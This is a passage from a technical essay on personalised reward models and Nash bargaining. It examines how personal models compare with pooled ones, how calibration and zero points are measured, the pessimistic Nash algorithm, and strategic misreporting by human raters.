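where T is the spread between people and s is the standard error of the person's own estimate. If T = 1 and s = 0.8, as with 50 answers and eight features, w is 0.61. With four answers and two features, it is 0.33.

Combining a person's own estimate with the population average is sensible for predicting choices. With T = 1 and s = 0.8, the person's own estimate has a typical error of 0.8, the population average has a typical error of 1, and the combination has a typical error of 0.62. In a bargain, though, the combination can lead to the wrong agreement. Suppose each party values its favourite output at 1, B at 0.4, and its least favourite output or no deal at 0. The population's average values for A, B and C are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2, and each party's estimate gives the population average half the weight.

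| | A | B | C | Coin flip between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1, true values | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Party 2, true values | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Crowd average | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Party 1, estimate | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Party 2, estimate | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.35 |

On the true values, the coin flip has a Nash product of 0.25 and B has 0.16, and both parties do better with the coin flip. On the estimates, B appears to be everyone's favourite, with a product of 0.42 against 0.12 for the coin flip, so the bargain picks B. Both parties then get a fifth less than the coin flip would have given them. Random errors differ between parties, but shrinkage pulls everyone's estimates towards the same point, which makes the parties look more alike than they are.

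In this example the bargain switches to B once the crowd's share of the weight exceeds one eighth, well below half. To keep the share below one eighth, the standard error has to be less than 0.38 times the spread between people. With eight features and a spread of 1, this takes at least 224 answers from each party, and with a spread of 0.5 it takes about 900.

Shrinkage also requires comparing utilities between people, which Nash's rule was supposed to avoid, because a crowd average has meaning only if everyone's rewards are on a common scale. Maria and Tom have the same utilities, but Tom answers less consistently, so his fitted reward for A is only 0.69 above B's, while hers is 1.39 above. Suppose the crowd's average reward for B is 1 higher than for A. If each estimate gives half its weight to the crowd average, Tom's ranks B first and Maria's still ranks A first. A bargain would then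 treat them as having different favourites only because Tom is less consistent.

The pull is strongest on the outputs where a party differs most from the crowd, so extra questions help most there. If the analyst already knows which agreements are in contention, asking about them directly may take even fewer answers. For a party with rewards of 4.5, 1.8 and 0, placing B by comparing it with A and C takes about 250 answers, while asking the party to choose between B and the coin flip takes about 85, if its choices between lotteries are no noisier than its choices between outputs.

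## How well the models predict people, and what that shows about utilities

Researchers nearly always test a personal reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher reward to the output the person chose, in comparisons not used to fit the model. Personal models can be much more accurate than a pooled model for simulated people, but for real people the experiments of 2025 and 2026 mostly show small gains or none. Accuracy depends only on which output gets the higher reward, while a Nash bargain depends on how much higher it is, so a model could predict a person's choices well and still give a bargainer the wrong utilities.

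### Personal models against models that know nobody

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, compared several personal reward models on conversations from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two unnamed language models a question and choose the better answer. They kept only users with at least five comparisons, questions that GPT-4o-mini rated as open to personalisation, and pairs of answers on which five language-model judges disagreed. That left 131 Chatbot Arena users with a median of 7 comparisons and 723 PRISM users with a median of 22.

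Besides variational preference learning, they tested PAL, which describes each user by weights on a few typical preferences, and GPO, a network that predicts a user's next choice from earlier ones. Their own method, SynthesizeMe, uses a language model to generate possible reasons for a user's past choices. It keeps the reasons that help predict the user's other choices and turns them into a short persona, which is added to the prompt of a language model that acts as judge. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B.

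| | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that knows nothing about the user | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| Judge with SynthesizeMe's persona and examples | 61.6% | 55.2% |
| GPO | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| Variational preference learning | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| Pooled reward model | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| Pooled reward model with personas | 67.3% | 63.1% |

The pooled model is easily the most accurate, but Ryan and colleagues gave it an advantage by training it on the full, unfiltered datasets, which hold tens of thousands of comparisons. The last two rows are a fairer test of what personal information adds. Across three model sizes and both datasets, adding personas, with or without examples of the user's choices, changed the pooled model's accuracy by between −2.5 and +1.4 points, all within the margin of error.

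The personas may not be very specific to the individuals they describe. PRISM users had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona matched its user's statement. The personas from the largest model strongly matched their own user's statement 56% of the time and a randomly chosen other user's statement 46–47% of the time. A lot of the Chatbot Arena personas describe someone who likes analytical depth, structured information or accuracy, which is true of many people.

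*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids guessing why users chose as they did. It uses questions people asked, each with four or five points that the asker wanted an answer to cover. For each of 2,830 users, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that covered those points and one that avoided them. When Gemini-3-Flash saw the asker's points, it picked the right response 98–99% of the time. Without any information about the asker, it was right 72–76% of the time, the best result in the benchmark. Most ordinary reward models scored between 60% and 75%.

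A model that knows nothing about a person can still predict their choices three times out of four. Ma and colleagues explain that personal wishes overlap with what nearly everybody wants, such as clear structure and practical advice. The rejected responses were also slightly worse overall. Annotators rated them 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 4.9 or more for the chosen ones. A classifier that counted only words like "the" and "of" reached 61–65% accuracy when trained on part of the benchmark. So 50% is too low a baseline for judging whether a model has learned anything about individuals.

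They also fine-tuned five reward models on Chatbot Arena data, and the ranking depended on the base model. On lifestyle questions, variational preference learning scored 67% against the pooled model's 58% with Llama-3.1-8B, but 57% against 71% with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. The test was also hard for personalised methods because each user had only one question, so the methods had to rely on a written profile instead of past comparisons. Larger models weren't always better. InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter reward model did worse than its 7-billion one in all three subject areas, although *PersRM-R1* (2025) reports that accuracy on its own personalisation tests rose consistently with size.

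Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, tested personal reward models against people's own writing. A language model read a summary of a user's past reviews on Amazon, Yelp or Google and wrote 64 explanations of why a product or place would suit that user. Each method picked one explanation, which was scored by how much its wording overlapped with the explanation from the user's own review. Six personal reward models, including LoRe, PAL, GPO and variational preference learning, learned about each user from up to eight earlier reviews. Ma, Zhang and Zhao turned these reviews into comparisons by marking the candidate with more overlap as the chosen one. They compared the six models with a small network that learned from overlap scores and got no labelled comparisons from the user it was choosing for.

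On Amazon the network scored 0.264, against 0.269 for GPO, 0.263 for variational preference learning and 0.250 for LoRe, and the order was similar on the other two sites. SynthesizeMe did little better than a random pick. The team then gave each user somebody else's fitted parameters, which changed the score of every trained method by at most 0.0008. They explain that the prompt included the user's profile, so all 64 candidates were already written for that user and there was little left to personalise. The experiment used word overlap as a proxy for preference and did not record any choices by people, so the swap is good evidence about what these models use but weak evidence about how much real people differ.

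### Why some papers report gains

*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the main published challenge to personal reward models. Kang reports that in this paper, models without personalisation often matched or beat personal ones, both at predicting choices and in the quality of the resulting outputs. Kang also cites papers that report gains from personalisation, and calls the evidence mixed. Differences in who made the choices explain much of the conflict.

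| | Who chose | Pooled | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poddar and colleagues | Two types of simulated user, without the pairs they agree on | 50% | 75% |
| Barreto and colleagues | Simulated newcomers, 30 answers each | 62.6% | 76.6% |
| Kim and Kim | Four types of simulated user | 57.1% | 61.6% |
| Lee and colleagues | PRISM users | 60.1% | 61.8% |
| Cai and colleagues | PRISM users | 64.2% | 64.9% |
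| Ryan and colleagues, pooled model with personas | PRISM users | 64.3% | 63.1% |
| Eldagla and colleagues | Community Alignment, median 225 answers each | 67% | 67% |

The table leaves out LoRe's published gain on PRISM because of the formatting fault in its files.

The amount of disagreement limits how much a personal model can gain over a pooled one, because a pooled model can do no better than side with the majority. Suppose raters always answer consistently, agree on 80% of pairs and split evenly on the rest. A perfect pooled model then scores 90% and a perfect set of personal models 100%. If the developer removes the pairs on which everyone agrees, the pooled model drops to 50% and the possible gain grows from 10 points to 50, although nobody's preferences have changed. Ryan and colleagues also filtered their data, but by disagreement between language-model judges. Judges disagree both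 about pairs that divide people and about pairs that are too close to call, on which people probably answer inconsistently too.

The gains on PRISM may be small because models often have only a handful of answers per person to fit. In Barreto and colleagues' simulation, a personal model needed between five and ten answers to outperform the pooled one. But a lack of data can't explain the result on Community Alignment, where the personal part added nothing even though each person gave more answers than in any other row. Kang's explanation is that personal data help when users are diverse enough to reveal the reward directions that matter. This could account for the pattern, though no one seems to have measured whether real raters meet that condition.

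### Accurate models that misplace the compromise

Any increasing transformation of a person's rewards predicts the same choices, but it can change the bargain. Suppose party 1 always chooses the better output and values A at 1, B at 0.60, a near-copy B′ at 0.59 and C at 0. One model gives these outputs rewards of 1, 0.05, 0.04 and 0, and predicts all six comparisons correctly. Another gives them 1, 0.59, 0.60 and 0, and gets only B against B′ wrong, for an accuracy of 83%. Now suppose party 2 has the same values with A and C swapped, and each model makes the same kind of mistake about both parties. Bargaining with the first model's rewards leads to a coin flip between A and C, which is worth 0.5 to each party. The second model is less accurate but leads to a better bargain, B′, which is worth 0.59 to each party and is almost the best outcome available.

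An experiment by Ma, Zhang and Zhao shows that the usual tests depend little on the spacing between candidates' scores. They trained the same small network with six objectives. One used the size of each candidate's score, and the others used only which candidate was better or the order of the whole set. On the review datasets, the overlap of the selected candidate differed by less than 0.003 between objectives, and no objective was best on every dataset. Picking the best of 64 candidates requires a good ordering near the top, so a model can do it equally well without information about how far apart the candidates are.

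Accuracy is an unreliable guide even to how well a reward model picks good outputs. Personalized RewardBench also used six of the reward models to choose the best of 16 responses, and separately to train a small language model. The reward model with the lowest accuracy, about 54% on average, produced the second-best outputs in both tests. Across the six, the rank correlation between accuracy and output quality was 0.26 for choosing and 0.37 for training. The paper describes this link as strong, and it is stronger than for two earlier benchmarks, but six models are too few to distinguish correlations of that size from chance.

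Accuracy gives some evidence about spacing. When rewards are weighted sums of shared features, a model with a wrong weight also gets some winners wrong, so predicting many trade-offs correctly constrains the weights, but only loosely. Ines's weights on detail and humour are 2 and 1, which puts the detailed answer two thirds of the way from the plain answer to the full one. A model that weights the two qualities equally puts it halfway. If the feature differences between outputs have length 1 and point in every direction equally often, the two models predict different winners for about 10% of the pairs, and Ines is nearly undecided on those pairs. The correct weights predict about 78.5% of her choices and the wrong ones about 76.7%. She would have to answer around 1,300 held-out questions before that gap reached two standard errors.

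*A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu et al., 2025) describes a person's explicit preferences as a list of weights between −1 and 1, one for each quality, and treats the size of each weight as the strength of the person's stance. But a model can get the sign of every weight right and predict most of the person's choices while getting the sizes badly wrong.

### Fitting the same person twice

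One check on the spacing is to divide Maria's answers at random into two halves, fit a reward to each, and see whether both fits put B in the same place between A and C. Psychologists use this split-half method to test questionnaires. If the spread between people in each weight is T, and s is the standard error of a weight fitted to half the answers, the expected correlation between the two sets of fitted weights is

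T² / (T² + s²).

With eight features and T = 1, the correlation is at most 0.44 for someone who has given 50 answers and 0.78 for someone who has given 225. A much lower correlation means that either the reward doesn't describe anything stable about the person or people differ less than assumed.

High agreement between the rewards fitted to the two halves of Maria's answers is harder to interpret. The two rewards will agree if the model has collapsed to nearly the same reward for everybody, or if it pulls both fits strongly towards the crowd average. The analyst should therefore subtract the reward that everybody shares, then check that Maria's two rewards agree with each other more than either agrees with one fitted to half of Tom's answers. Maria's two rewards can also agree because they share an error. If she finds technical answers hard to judge, both will understate how much she cares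 about them.

Eldagla and colleagues found a close match between two halves of a population, which is good evidence that the crowd's reward is reproducible but doesn't test whether any individual's is. The swap by Ma, Zhang and Zhao and the persona test by Ryan and colleagues compare the right person's estimate with somebody else's. The right person's estimate had no advantage in the swap and an advantage of about ten points in the persona test. Neither test re-estimates the same person's reward from a separate set of answers. Personalized RewardBench can't support such a test because it has only one question per user.

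### Whether the probabilities are right for each person

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people make each choice. Among the pairs for which it gives one output an 80% chance, people should pick that output about 80% of the time. Calibration is a better test of spacing than accuracy is, because stretching the rewards changes the predicted probabilities but not which output the model favors. If an analyst mistook Maria's strengths of 36, 9 and 1 for Bradley–Terry rewards, the model would give her a nearly 100% chance of picking A over B, though she does so only 80% of the time.

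The best published figures among these methods come from Lee and colleagues, whose variational model cut average calibration error by about two thirds on PRISM but not at all on the Reddit summaries. An average like this can hide large errors about individuals. In the earlier group, all members put A at 4 and C at 0, but half put B at 0.8 and half at 3.2. A single reward fitted to the whole group predicts that A beats B about 84% of the time, close to the group's actual 83%. But the actual rate is 96% for the members who put B at 0.8 and 69% for the others.

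Checking the model's calibration for one person takes many answers. If the model gives an 80% probability to one output in each of 100 pairs, the share of those outputs that Maria picks has a standard error of four points. The 40 Reddit workers gave enough comparisons for this, but a typical PRISM user gave far too few. Another check needs fewer answers from each person. It pools people, but sorts each person's pairs by whether both outputs lie in the lower or the upper part of that person's own reward scale. If the model places compromises too close to people's favourites, it will be overconfident about the lower pairs and underconfident about the upper ones. This check would detect a distortion that most people share, such as too much shrinkage towards an output that the crowd likes, but would miss errors that run in opposite directions for different people.

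(When Ma, Zhang and Zhao call general reward models poorly calibrated for personalisation, they mean that the models choose badly from a set of candidates, which is a different complaint.)

Suppose the model passes, and Maria picks the predicted output in 73 of the 100 pairs for which it gave a probability of 73%. The model is perfectly calibrated on these pairs, but that doesn't show how strong Maria's preferences are. She may lean slightly towards one output in every pair and waver, in which case a reward difference of 1 describes her preferences. Or she may be completely sure about every pair, while the model predicts her tastes only well enough to be right 73 times. The reward difference then reflects the model's uncertainty about her, and turning it into a utility difference would be a mistake.

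### Asking again weeks later

Asking Maria the same questions twice shows whether the 73% comes from randomness in her choices or from the model's ignorance of her preferences. If she picks one output with probability p each time, independently, her two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). For p = 0.73, she should change her answer on about 39 of the 100 pairs. If she changes almost none, her preferences are firm and the 73% comes from the model's ignorance.

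How often she changes her answers also shows how accurate any model of her could be. Suppose she changes her answer to a quarter of the repeated questions. If she answers half the questions at random and is certain about the rest, the best possible model gets 75% of her answers right. If her preference for one answer is equally strong on every question, the best possible model gets about 85%, so the limit is somewhere between 75% and 85%. Without knowing how often people change their answers, we can't tell whether 64% accuracy on PRISM is poor or close to the limit.

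In economists' laboratory experiments, people who face the same choice between two lotteries a second time commonly change their answer in a fifth to a third of cases. That rate may not hold for chatbot answers, which are longer and easier to skim, and PRISM's comparisons can't be used to measure it. PRISM's users scored several responses at a time from 1 to 100, and Ryan and colleagues turned each set of scores into all the possible pairs. A person who scores three responses 90, 70 and 20 produces three comparisons that can't contradict one another, because they all come from the same ranking. These pairs look more consistent than separate answers would, and they aren't three independent pieces of evidence.

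If Maria is asked again after ten minutes, she may remember what she said. If she is asked after some weeks, a different answer may mean that she wavers or that her preferences have changed. Asking at two different intervals helps to distinguish these, since wavering shouldn't increase with time once she has forgotten her first answer. Guan and colleagues list drifting preferences among the technical problems of personalised alignment, and note that most studies assume a person's explicit preferences stay the same whatever the context and the response. Ryan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that academic researchers had no large dataset of real people's preferences over hundreds of conversations, and called for one in which users return repeatedly.

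PRISM's scores offer another test of spacing that needs no new data. For the person who gave 90, 70 and 20, the middle response lies 50/70, or 0.71, of the way from the worst to the best. An analyst could fit personal rewards to the comparisons alone, compute the same fraction from the rewards, and check how closely the two fractions agree across several hundred people. A score out of 100 isn't a utility for lotteries, and people use such scales differently, so agreement wouldn't replace the lottery test. But if the fractions from the rewards had no relation to those from the scores, it would be hard to defend using them in a bargain.

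## Putting the estimates into a bargaining solution

Even if a model passes these checks and gets the spacing of each party's rewards right, the designer still has to weigh one party's rewards against another's. Preference comparisons don't determine the zero or the unit of each party's scale, and the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash rules differ in which of the two they need.

| Rule | Zero | Unit | What ordinary comparisons supply |
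|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Not needed | The same for every party | No common unit, because each party's noise scale sets its own |
| Egalitarian | The same for every party | The same for every party | Neither |
| Nash | Each party's own value for no agreement | Not needed | The zero, but only if people also compare outputs with no agreement |

Zhong and colleagues treat the three rules as members of one family. If V_m is the expected reward of a policy for party m, and all the values are positive, each member of the family scores the policy by

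((1/M) · Σ_m V_m^α)^(1/α).

With α = 1 this is the average. As α approaches 0 it becomes the M-th root of the product, and as α goes to minus infinity it becomes the smallest value. Only α = 0 gives the same choice after someone multiplies one party's rewards by a positive number, and only α = 1 gives the same choice after someone adds a constant to them. No member of the family gives the same choice after both changes, although comparisons don't determine either the multiplier or the constant. Nash's bargaining solution does, but it requires a disagreement point, so the designer needs one more number from each party.

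### What an arbitrary zero costs

Output X gives party 1 a reward of 3 and party 2 a reward of 1. Output Y gives them 2 and 1.6. The products are 3 and 3.2, so the bargaining solution is Y. If the designer adds 2 to every reward, the products become 5 × 3 = 15 for X and 4 × 3.6 = 14.4 for Y, so the solution changes to X. No comparison between X and Y could show which zero point is right.

Adding a constant c to both rewards turns the product into

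(c + u₁)(c + u₂) = c² + c(u₁ + u₂) + u₁u₂.

The first term is the same for every output. When c is large, the second term outweighs the third, so the rule picks the output with the larger sum. X's sum is 4 and Y's is 3.6, so the rule picks X for any c above 0.5. The same happens with more parties, because log(c + u) is close to log c + u/c when c is large, so the sum of these logarithms ranks outputs by the sum of the rewards. A large constant thus turns the Nash rule into the utilitarian rule. If lotteries are allowed, the change is gradual. The best lottery gives X with probability 1/3 at c = 0, and this probability rises steadily to 1 at c = 2.

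Adding a constant also means that the parties' rewards need a common unit, as they do under the utilitarian rule. Suppose party 2 has the same preferences but answers twice as consistently, so that its fitted rewards are 2 for X and 3.2 for Y. Without a constant, Y still wins, by 6.4 to 6. With a constant of 2, the products are 20 for X and 20.8 for Y, so the winner changes from X to Y only because party 2 became more consistent.

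The constant C₀ that Zhong and colleagues add has the same effect, so its value can change the chosen policy. They require C₀ to be larger than BL, where B is the maximum allowed length of a weight vector and L is the maximum length of a feature vector, because without the constant a reward could be as low as −BL.

This requirement brings the rule closer to the utilitarian one, because C₀ has to exceed the largest reward that the model permits, which may be far larger than any that occurs. Suppose actual rewards lie between −1 and 1, but the developer cautiously allows BL = 10. With C₀ = 10, raising a party's reward from −1 to 0 multiplies the product by 10/9, and raising it from 0 to 1 multiplies the product by 11/10. On a logarithmic scale, the worse-off party's gain counts only about 11% more than the better-off party's. In bargaining terms, the constant gives every party a disagreement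 value of −C₀, as if having no agreement were worse than the worst output the model can represent. In an appendix, Zhong and colleagues also give the bargaining version, in which each party has its own zero, but their algorithm uses the common constant.

### Asking people about no agreement

The designer can measure the zero by making "no agreement" one of the options. For each prompt, raters compare ordinary outputs with a fallback o, which stands for what they would get without a deal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gain from output x is then the log-odds of choosing it over the fallback:

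R(x) − R(o) = log( P(x over o) / P(o over x) ).

| | Party 1 picks it over the fallback | Party 1's gain | Party 2 picks it over the fallback | Party 2's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 3 | 73% | 1 | 3 |
| Y | 88% | 2 | 83% | 1.6 | 3.2 |

The designer doesn't need to know either party's noise scale, because it only changes the unit of that party's rewards. Subtracting the fallback's reward on each prompt also removes the constant that comparisons leave undetermined for that prompt. A policy's gain for a party is the average of these differences over prompts. Any policy that gives some party a negative gain is ruled out, because that party would prefer no deal.

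The designer has to estimate party 2's fallback, which sets the zero, to within 0.2. If the fallback were 0.2 lower, party 2's gains would be 1.2 and 1.8 instead of 1 and 1.6, and X and Y would tie at 3.6. If it were any lower, X would win. Getting the standard error down to 0.1 takes about 500 comparisons of X with the fallback, even if the difference between X and Y is already known exactly.

A bad fallback makes gains harder to measure, because people choose almost any answer over it and their choices give little information. The designer can instead compare the fallback with a poor answer, the poor answer with a mediocre one, and so on, and add up the differences. This takes fewer comparisons but relies more heavily on the Bradley–Terry model. Comparing an answer with no answer is also a different kind of question from comparing two answers, so the noise may differ. Suppose party 1's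 noise scale is twice as large when the fallback is involved. Y's gain of 2 then looks like 1, and if the designer keeps the correct difference of 1 between X and Y, X's gain looks like 2. The products are 2 for X and 1.6 for Y, so X wins by mistake.

The designer also has to choose the fallback, which might be the chatbot that people use now, a refusal, or no chatbot at all. The formula allows each party a different fallback, which makes sense if one organisation could build its own system and another could not. But everybody has to understand their own fallback correctly. Crawford (1980), in *A Note on the Zeuthen-Harsanyi Theory of Bargaining*, examined a theory of how bargainers make concessions, which many economists regarded as a second justification for Nash's solution. The theory's conclusions can be extremely sensitive to small departures from the assumption that both sides see the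 costs of disagreement in the same way. A designer who computes the solution doesn't rely on that theory, but raters who interpret "no agreement" differently will still give zero points that don't belong to the same bargaining problem.

### The pessimistic Nash algorithm

Estimated rewards contain errors, and a policy that maximises an estimated product will tend to choose outputs whose rewards are overestimated. Zhong and colleagues guard against this by scoring each policy on the worst rewards that still fit the data reasonably well:

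1. Fit all the parties' rewards together. Each party's weight vector θ_m is a combination of r directions that all the parties share.
2. Surround each party's estimate with a confidence set. It contains every weight vector whose reward differences, on the pairs that the party compared, are within a distance Γ of the estimate's. (The distance is the root mean square.) Γ is a constant times the error bound for jointly fitted rewards, so the true weights lie inside all the sets with high probability.
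3. For each policy π, find the lowest Nash welfare that any combination of weights from these sets gives:

 Ĵ(π) = min over θ₁, …, θ_M of Π_m V_m(π)^(1/M).

4. Choose the policy π̂ with the highest Ĵ.

The product in step 3 is lowest when each party's value is lowest, because each party has its own set and all the values are positive. If we ignore the limit on the length of the weights, the lowest value for party m is its estimated value minus Γ times a penalty. The penalty is large when the policy's outputs have features that hardly varied among the pairs the party compared.

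In the example, suppose the plausible error is 0.1 for each reward except party 1's reward for Y, where it is 0.5 because party 1 rarely saw outputs like Y. The pessimistic products are 2.9 × 0.9 = 2.61 for X and 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 for Y, so the algorithm chooses X, although Y has the higher estimated product. If all the errors were 0.1, Y's pessimistic product would be 2.85 and the algorithm would choose Y.

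Pessimism can favour a party whose preferences are poorly known. If party 1's comparisons are poor for every output, the algorithm subtracts about the same amount from party 1's value for each one, which has the same effect as giving party 1 a better fallback. Subtracting 0.5 from party 1's rewards gives products of 2.5 for X and 2.4 for Y, so party 1 gets its favourite, X, because the designer knows less about party 1. The effect is small when C₀ is large, because the subtraction is then a small part of every factor.

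Zhong and colleagues' Theorem 3.4 bounds what the algorithm loses. Let J be the true Nash welfare, meaning the M-th root of the product, and π* the best deterministic policy. With probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ constant × C* × √( (1/n) · ( r² + d·r²·log d / M + log(M/δ) ) ).

The square root is the error bound for jointly fitted rewards. C* is the penalty for the best policy, taken for the party whose comparisons cover that policy worst. The proof splits the loss into three parts:

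J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The second part can't be positive because π̂ has the highest pessimistic score. The third can't be positive because a pessimistic score is never above the true one, as long as the true weights lie in the confidence sets. That leaves the amount by which pessimism undervalues the best policy, so the data only need to cover the best policy well, not every policy the algorithm might consider.

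The same bound holds when the utilitarian or egalitarian rule replaces Nash's. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the choice of rule mostly affects what counts as a good outcome and makes little difference to how hard it is to learn the rewards. They also prove that the chosen policy is approximately Pareto efficient, meaning that no other deterministic policy is at least as good for everyone and better for some party by more than a fraction τ. The bound on τ has an extra factor of M, so it weakens as the number of parties grows. Because τ is a fraction of a value that includes the constant C₀, the same improvement is a smaller fraction when C₀ is larger.

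Zhong and colleagues simulated three prompts with nine possible outputs each, so their program could check all 729 deterministic policies. Their method lost less Nash welfare than a pooled reward model at every sample size. The pooled model's loss remained substantial however much data it was fitted to, even when the fit weighted each party equally. A language model has too many possible policies to list. For that case, they suggest solving the max–min problem approximately with gradient methods, but they haven't tested this.

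The guarantee rests on several assumptions besides the linear Bradley–Terry model:

- The parties are known, and the dataset records which party gave each comparison. Groups that a mixture model has inferred don't qualify.
- Every party gives the same number of answers, n. If they don't, n is the smallest number.
- The policy gives one definite output per prompt. If b = 0.4 in the example with A, B and C, this excludes the coin flip between A and C. A policy that serves many similar prompts can get round the restriction by answering half of them with A and half with C.
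- The zero is fixed in advance, through C₀.
- Everyone answers truthfully.

### Parties who answer strategically

The assumption that people answer truthfully may hold for paid raters, who rarely use the system they are judging and have little reason to lie. But parties to a bargain know that their answers will affect what they get, which gives them a reason to lie.

Pooling doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that because a pooled model ranks outputs by their Borda count, raters can gain by doing so, as voters can under the Borda rule. In the earlier 60/40 example, the larger group ranks the outputs A, B, C and the smaller group ranks them B, C, A. B wins with a Borda total of 1.4 to A's 1.2. If the larger group pretends to rank B last, B's total falls to 0.8 and A wins. A would also win if slightly more than a third of the larger group did this.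 If the whole larger group does it, the smaller group can respond by pretending to rank C first, B second and A last. C's total then rises to 1.4 and C wins, although every rater prefers B to C.

Under Nash's rule, a party gains nothing by exaggerating all its preferences equally, which it could do by answering more consistently than it feels. This changes only the unit of its utilities, which doesn't affect the result. Under the utilitarian rule, the same exaggeration would give it more influence. But even under Nash's rule, a party can gain by misreporting its zero or its spacing. If party 1, which prefers X to Y, pretends that the fallback is 0.5 better than it is, its gains become 2.5 and 1.5, and X wins with a product of gains of 2.5 against 2.4 for Y. To do this, party 1 only has to choose X over the fallback 92% of the time instead of 95%, and Y over the fallback 82% of the time instead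 of 88%, which means changing about nine answers in 200.

Lying about the spacing means understating the value of a compromise. In the two-party example with A, B and C, if both parties are honest, the solution at b = 0.6 is B, worth 0.6 to each. If only party 1 lies and claims that B is worth 0.45 to it, the solution becomes B with probability 10/11 and A otherwise, which is really worth about 0.64 to party 1. If both parties make this claim, the product of their claimed utilities for B falls to about 0.20. A coin flip between A and C has a product of 0.25, so it becomes the solution, and each party gets 0.5 instead of the 0.6 it would have got if both had been honest.

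Economists worked out how parties would misreport their utilities under Nash's rule decades before anyone used the rule with reward models. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) summarises the results. If everyone knows how each party ranks the possible agreements, parties can lie only about their cardinal utilities, and each does best to report the least concave utility that fits its ranking, whatever the others report. Kannai proved this in 1977, as did Crawford and Varian (1979) in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*. Concavity expresses dislike of risk. If two people divide a dollar, one with utility √x for a share x and the other with utility x, Nash's rule gives the first person a third. If that person also claims to have utility x, each gets half. When parties may not claim to like risk, both report x and the dollar splits equally whatever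 their true utilities are, so the bargain no longer uses the cardinal information that the designer collected.

When the rankings are private too, no single report is best against everything the other side might do. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) studies two people who divide several goods and may report any increasing, concave utility. Suppose each had the same budget and bought what they liked at market-clearing prices, with neither able to buy more of a good than exists. Sobel proved that every division they could reach this way with their true utilities is an equilibrium outcome of the reporting game, where neither can gain by changing their own report, so lying can lead to quite a fair result.

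A chatbot that gives everyone the same policy is more like a public good than a pile of goods to divide. Kıbrıs extends Sobel's result to public goods. The fair outcome is now one in which each person pays their own price per unit of the good, and at those prices everyone wants the same amount of it. Every such outcome is again an equilibrium of the reporting game. To show the converse, that equilibria in which everyone reports a linear utility are always fair in this sense, Kıbrıs needs a further assumption, such as that everybody prefers any bundle with some of each good to any bundle that lacks one. Without it, an equilibrium can be worse for everyone than some other available outcome, even with two parties. (The counterexample uses an artificial rule that hands the decision to one party or the other, so it doesn't show that Nash's rule fails in this way.)

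Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a method strategyproof if nobody can do better than answering according to their true reward, whatever the others answer. They prove that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor the utilitarian version of Zhong and colleagues' method is strategyproof. In their example, output a has features (½, ½) and output b has features (¾, 0). Labeller 1 cares only about the first feature and labeller 2 only about the second. Honest reports give total rewards of 1 for a and ¾ for b, so a wins and labeller 1 gets ½. If labeller 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, the totals become ½ for a and ¾ for b, so b wins and labeller 1 gets ¾.

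In this example, using the measured disagreement point of 0 reduces what labeller 1 gains from this lie under Nash's rule, but doesn't remove the gain. Labeller 1 falsely reports that a is worth 0, and b is worth 0 to labeller 2, so both products are 0 and the outputs tie. If lotteries are allowed, the rule picks a and b with equal probability, and the true value of that lottery to labeller 1 is 0.625. If a constant of 2 is added to every reward instead, honest reports give a the higher product, 6.25 to 5.5, but the false report cuts a's product to 5, so b wins and labeller 1 gets the full ¾.

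Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a single labeller can make the utilitarian version of the method choose an almost arbitrarily bad policy by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about. Requiring strategyproofness can also lead to a bad policy, because in the worst case any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, where k is the number of labellers. The proof turns each case into an election and applies a classical theorem about voting. A strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose from one fixed pair of options, and each kind of rule does very badly in some elections. This is a worst-case result, and the method may lose much less with ordinary preferences.

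Their own method leaves labellers a small incentive to lie. It fits each labeller's weights separately and takes the median weight across labellers for each feature. As before, it then chooses the policy that does best under pessimistic estimates. Using the median limits the effect of exaggeration. For example, if three people's weights on humour are −1, 0.5 and 2, the third person gains nothing by claiming 20, because the median is still 0.5. What a labeller can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n) if the policy can vary each feature independently. With many labellers and enough data, the result approaches the policy with the best average reward.

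The median has serious drawbacks as a substitute for a bargain. It is meant to give a high average reward, so it needs a common unit for different people's rewards. It also depends on which features the developer uses, since rotated features would fit equally well but give different medians. If 60% of people want formal replies and 40% want casual ones, the median weight on formality belongs to someone who wants formal replies, so the minority gets nothing.

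### Rules that use only pairwise preferences

Most of these difficulties come from turning comparisons into utilities. Zhong and colleagues' method for cyclic preferences avoids this step. For each prompt and party, it estimates how often the party prefers each output to each other output, then averages over parties with equal weights. It then looks for a von Neumann winner, a lottery over outputs that people prefer at least half the time, on average, to any other output or lottery. One always exists because the problem is a two-player zero-sum game. As before, the method subtracts an allowance for uncertainty before solving the game.

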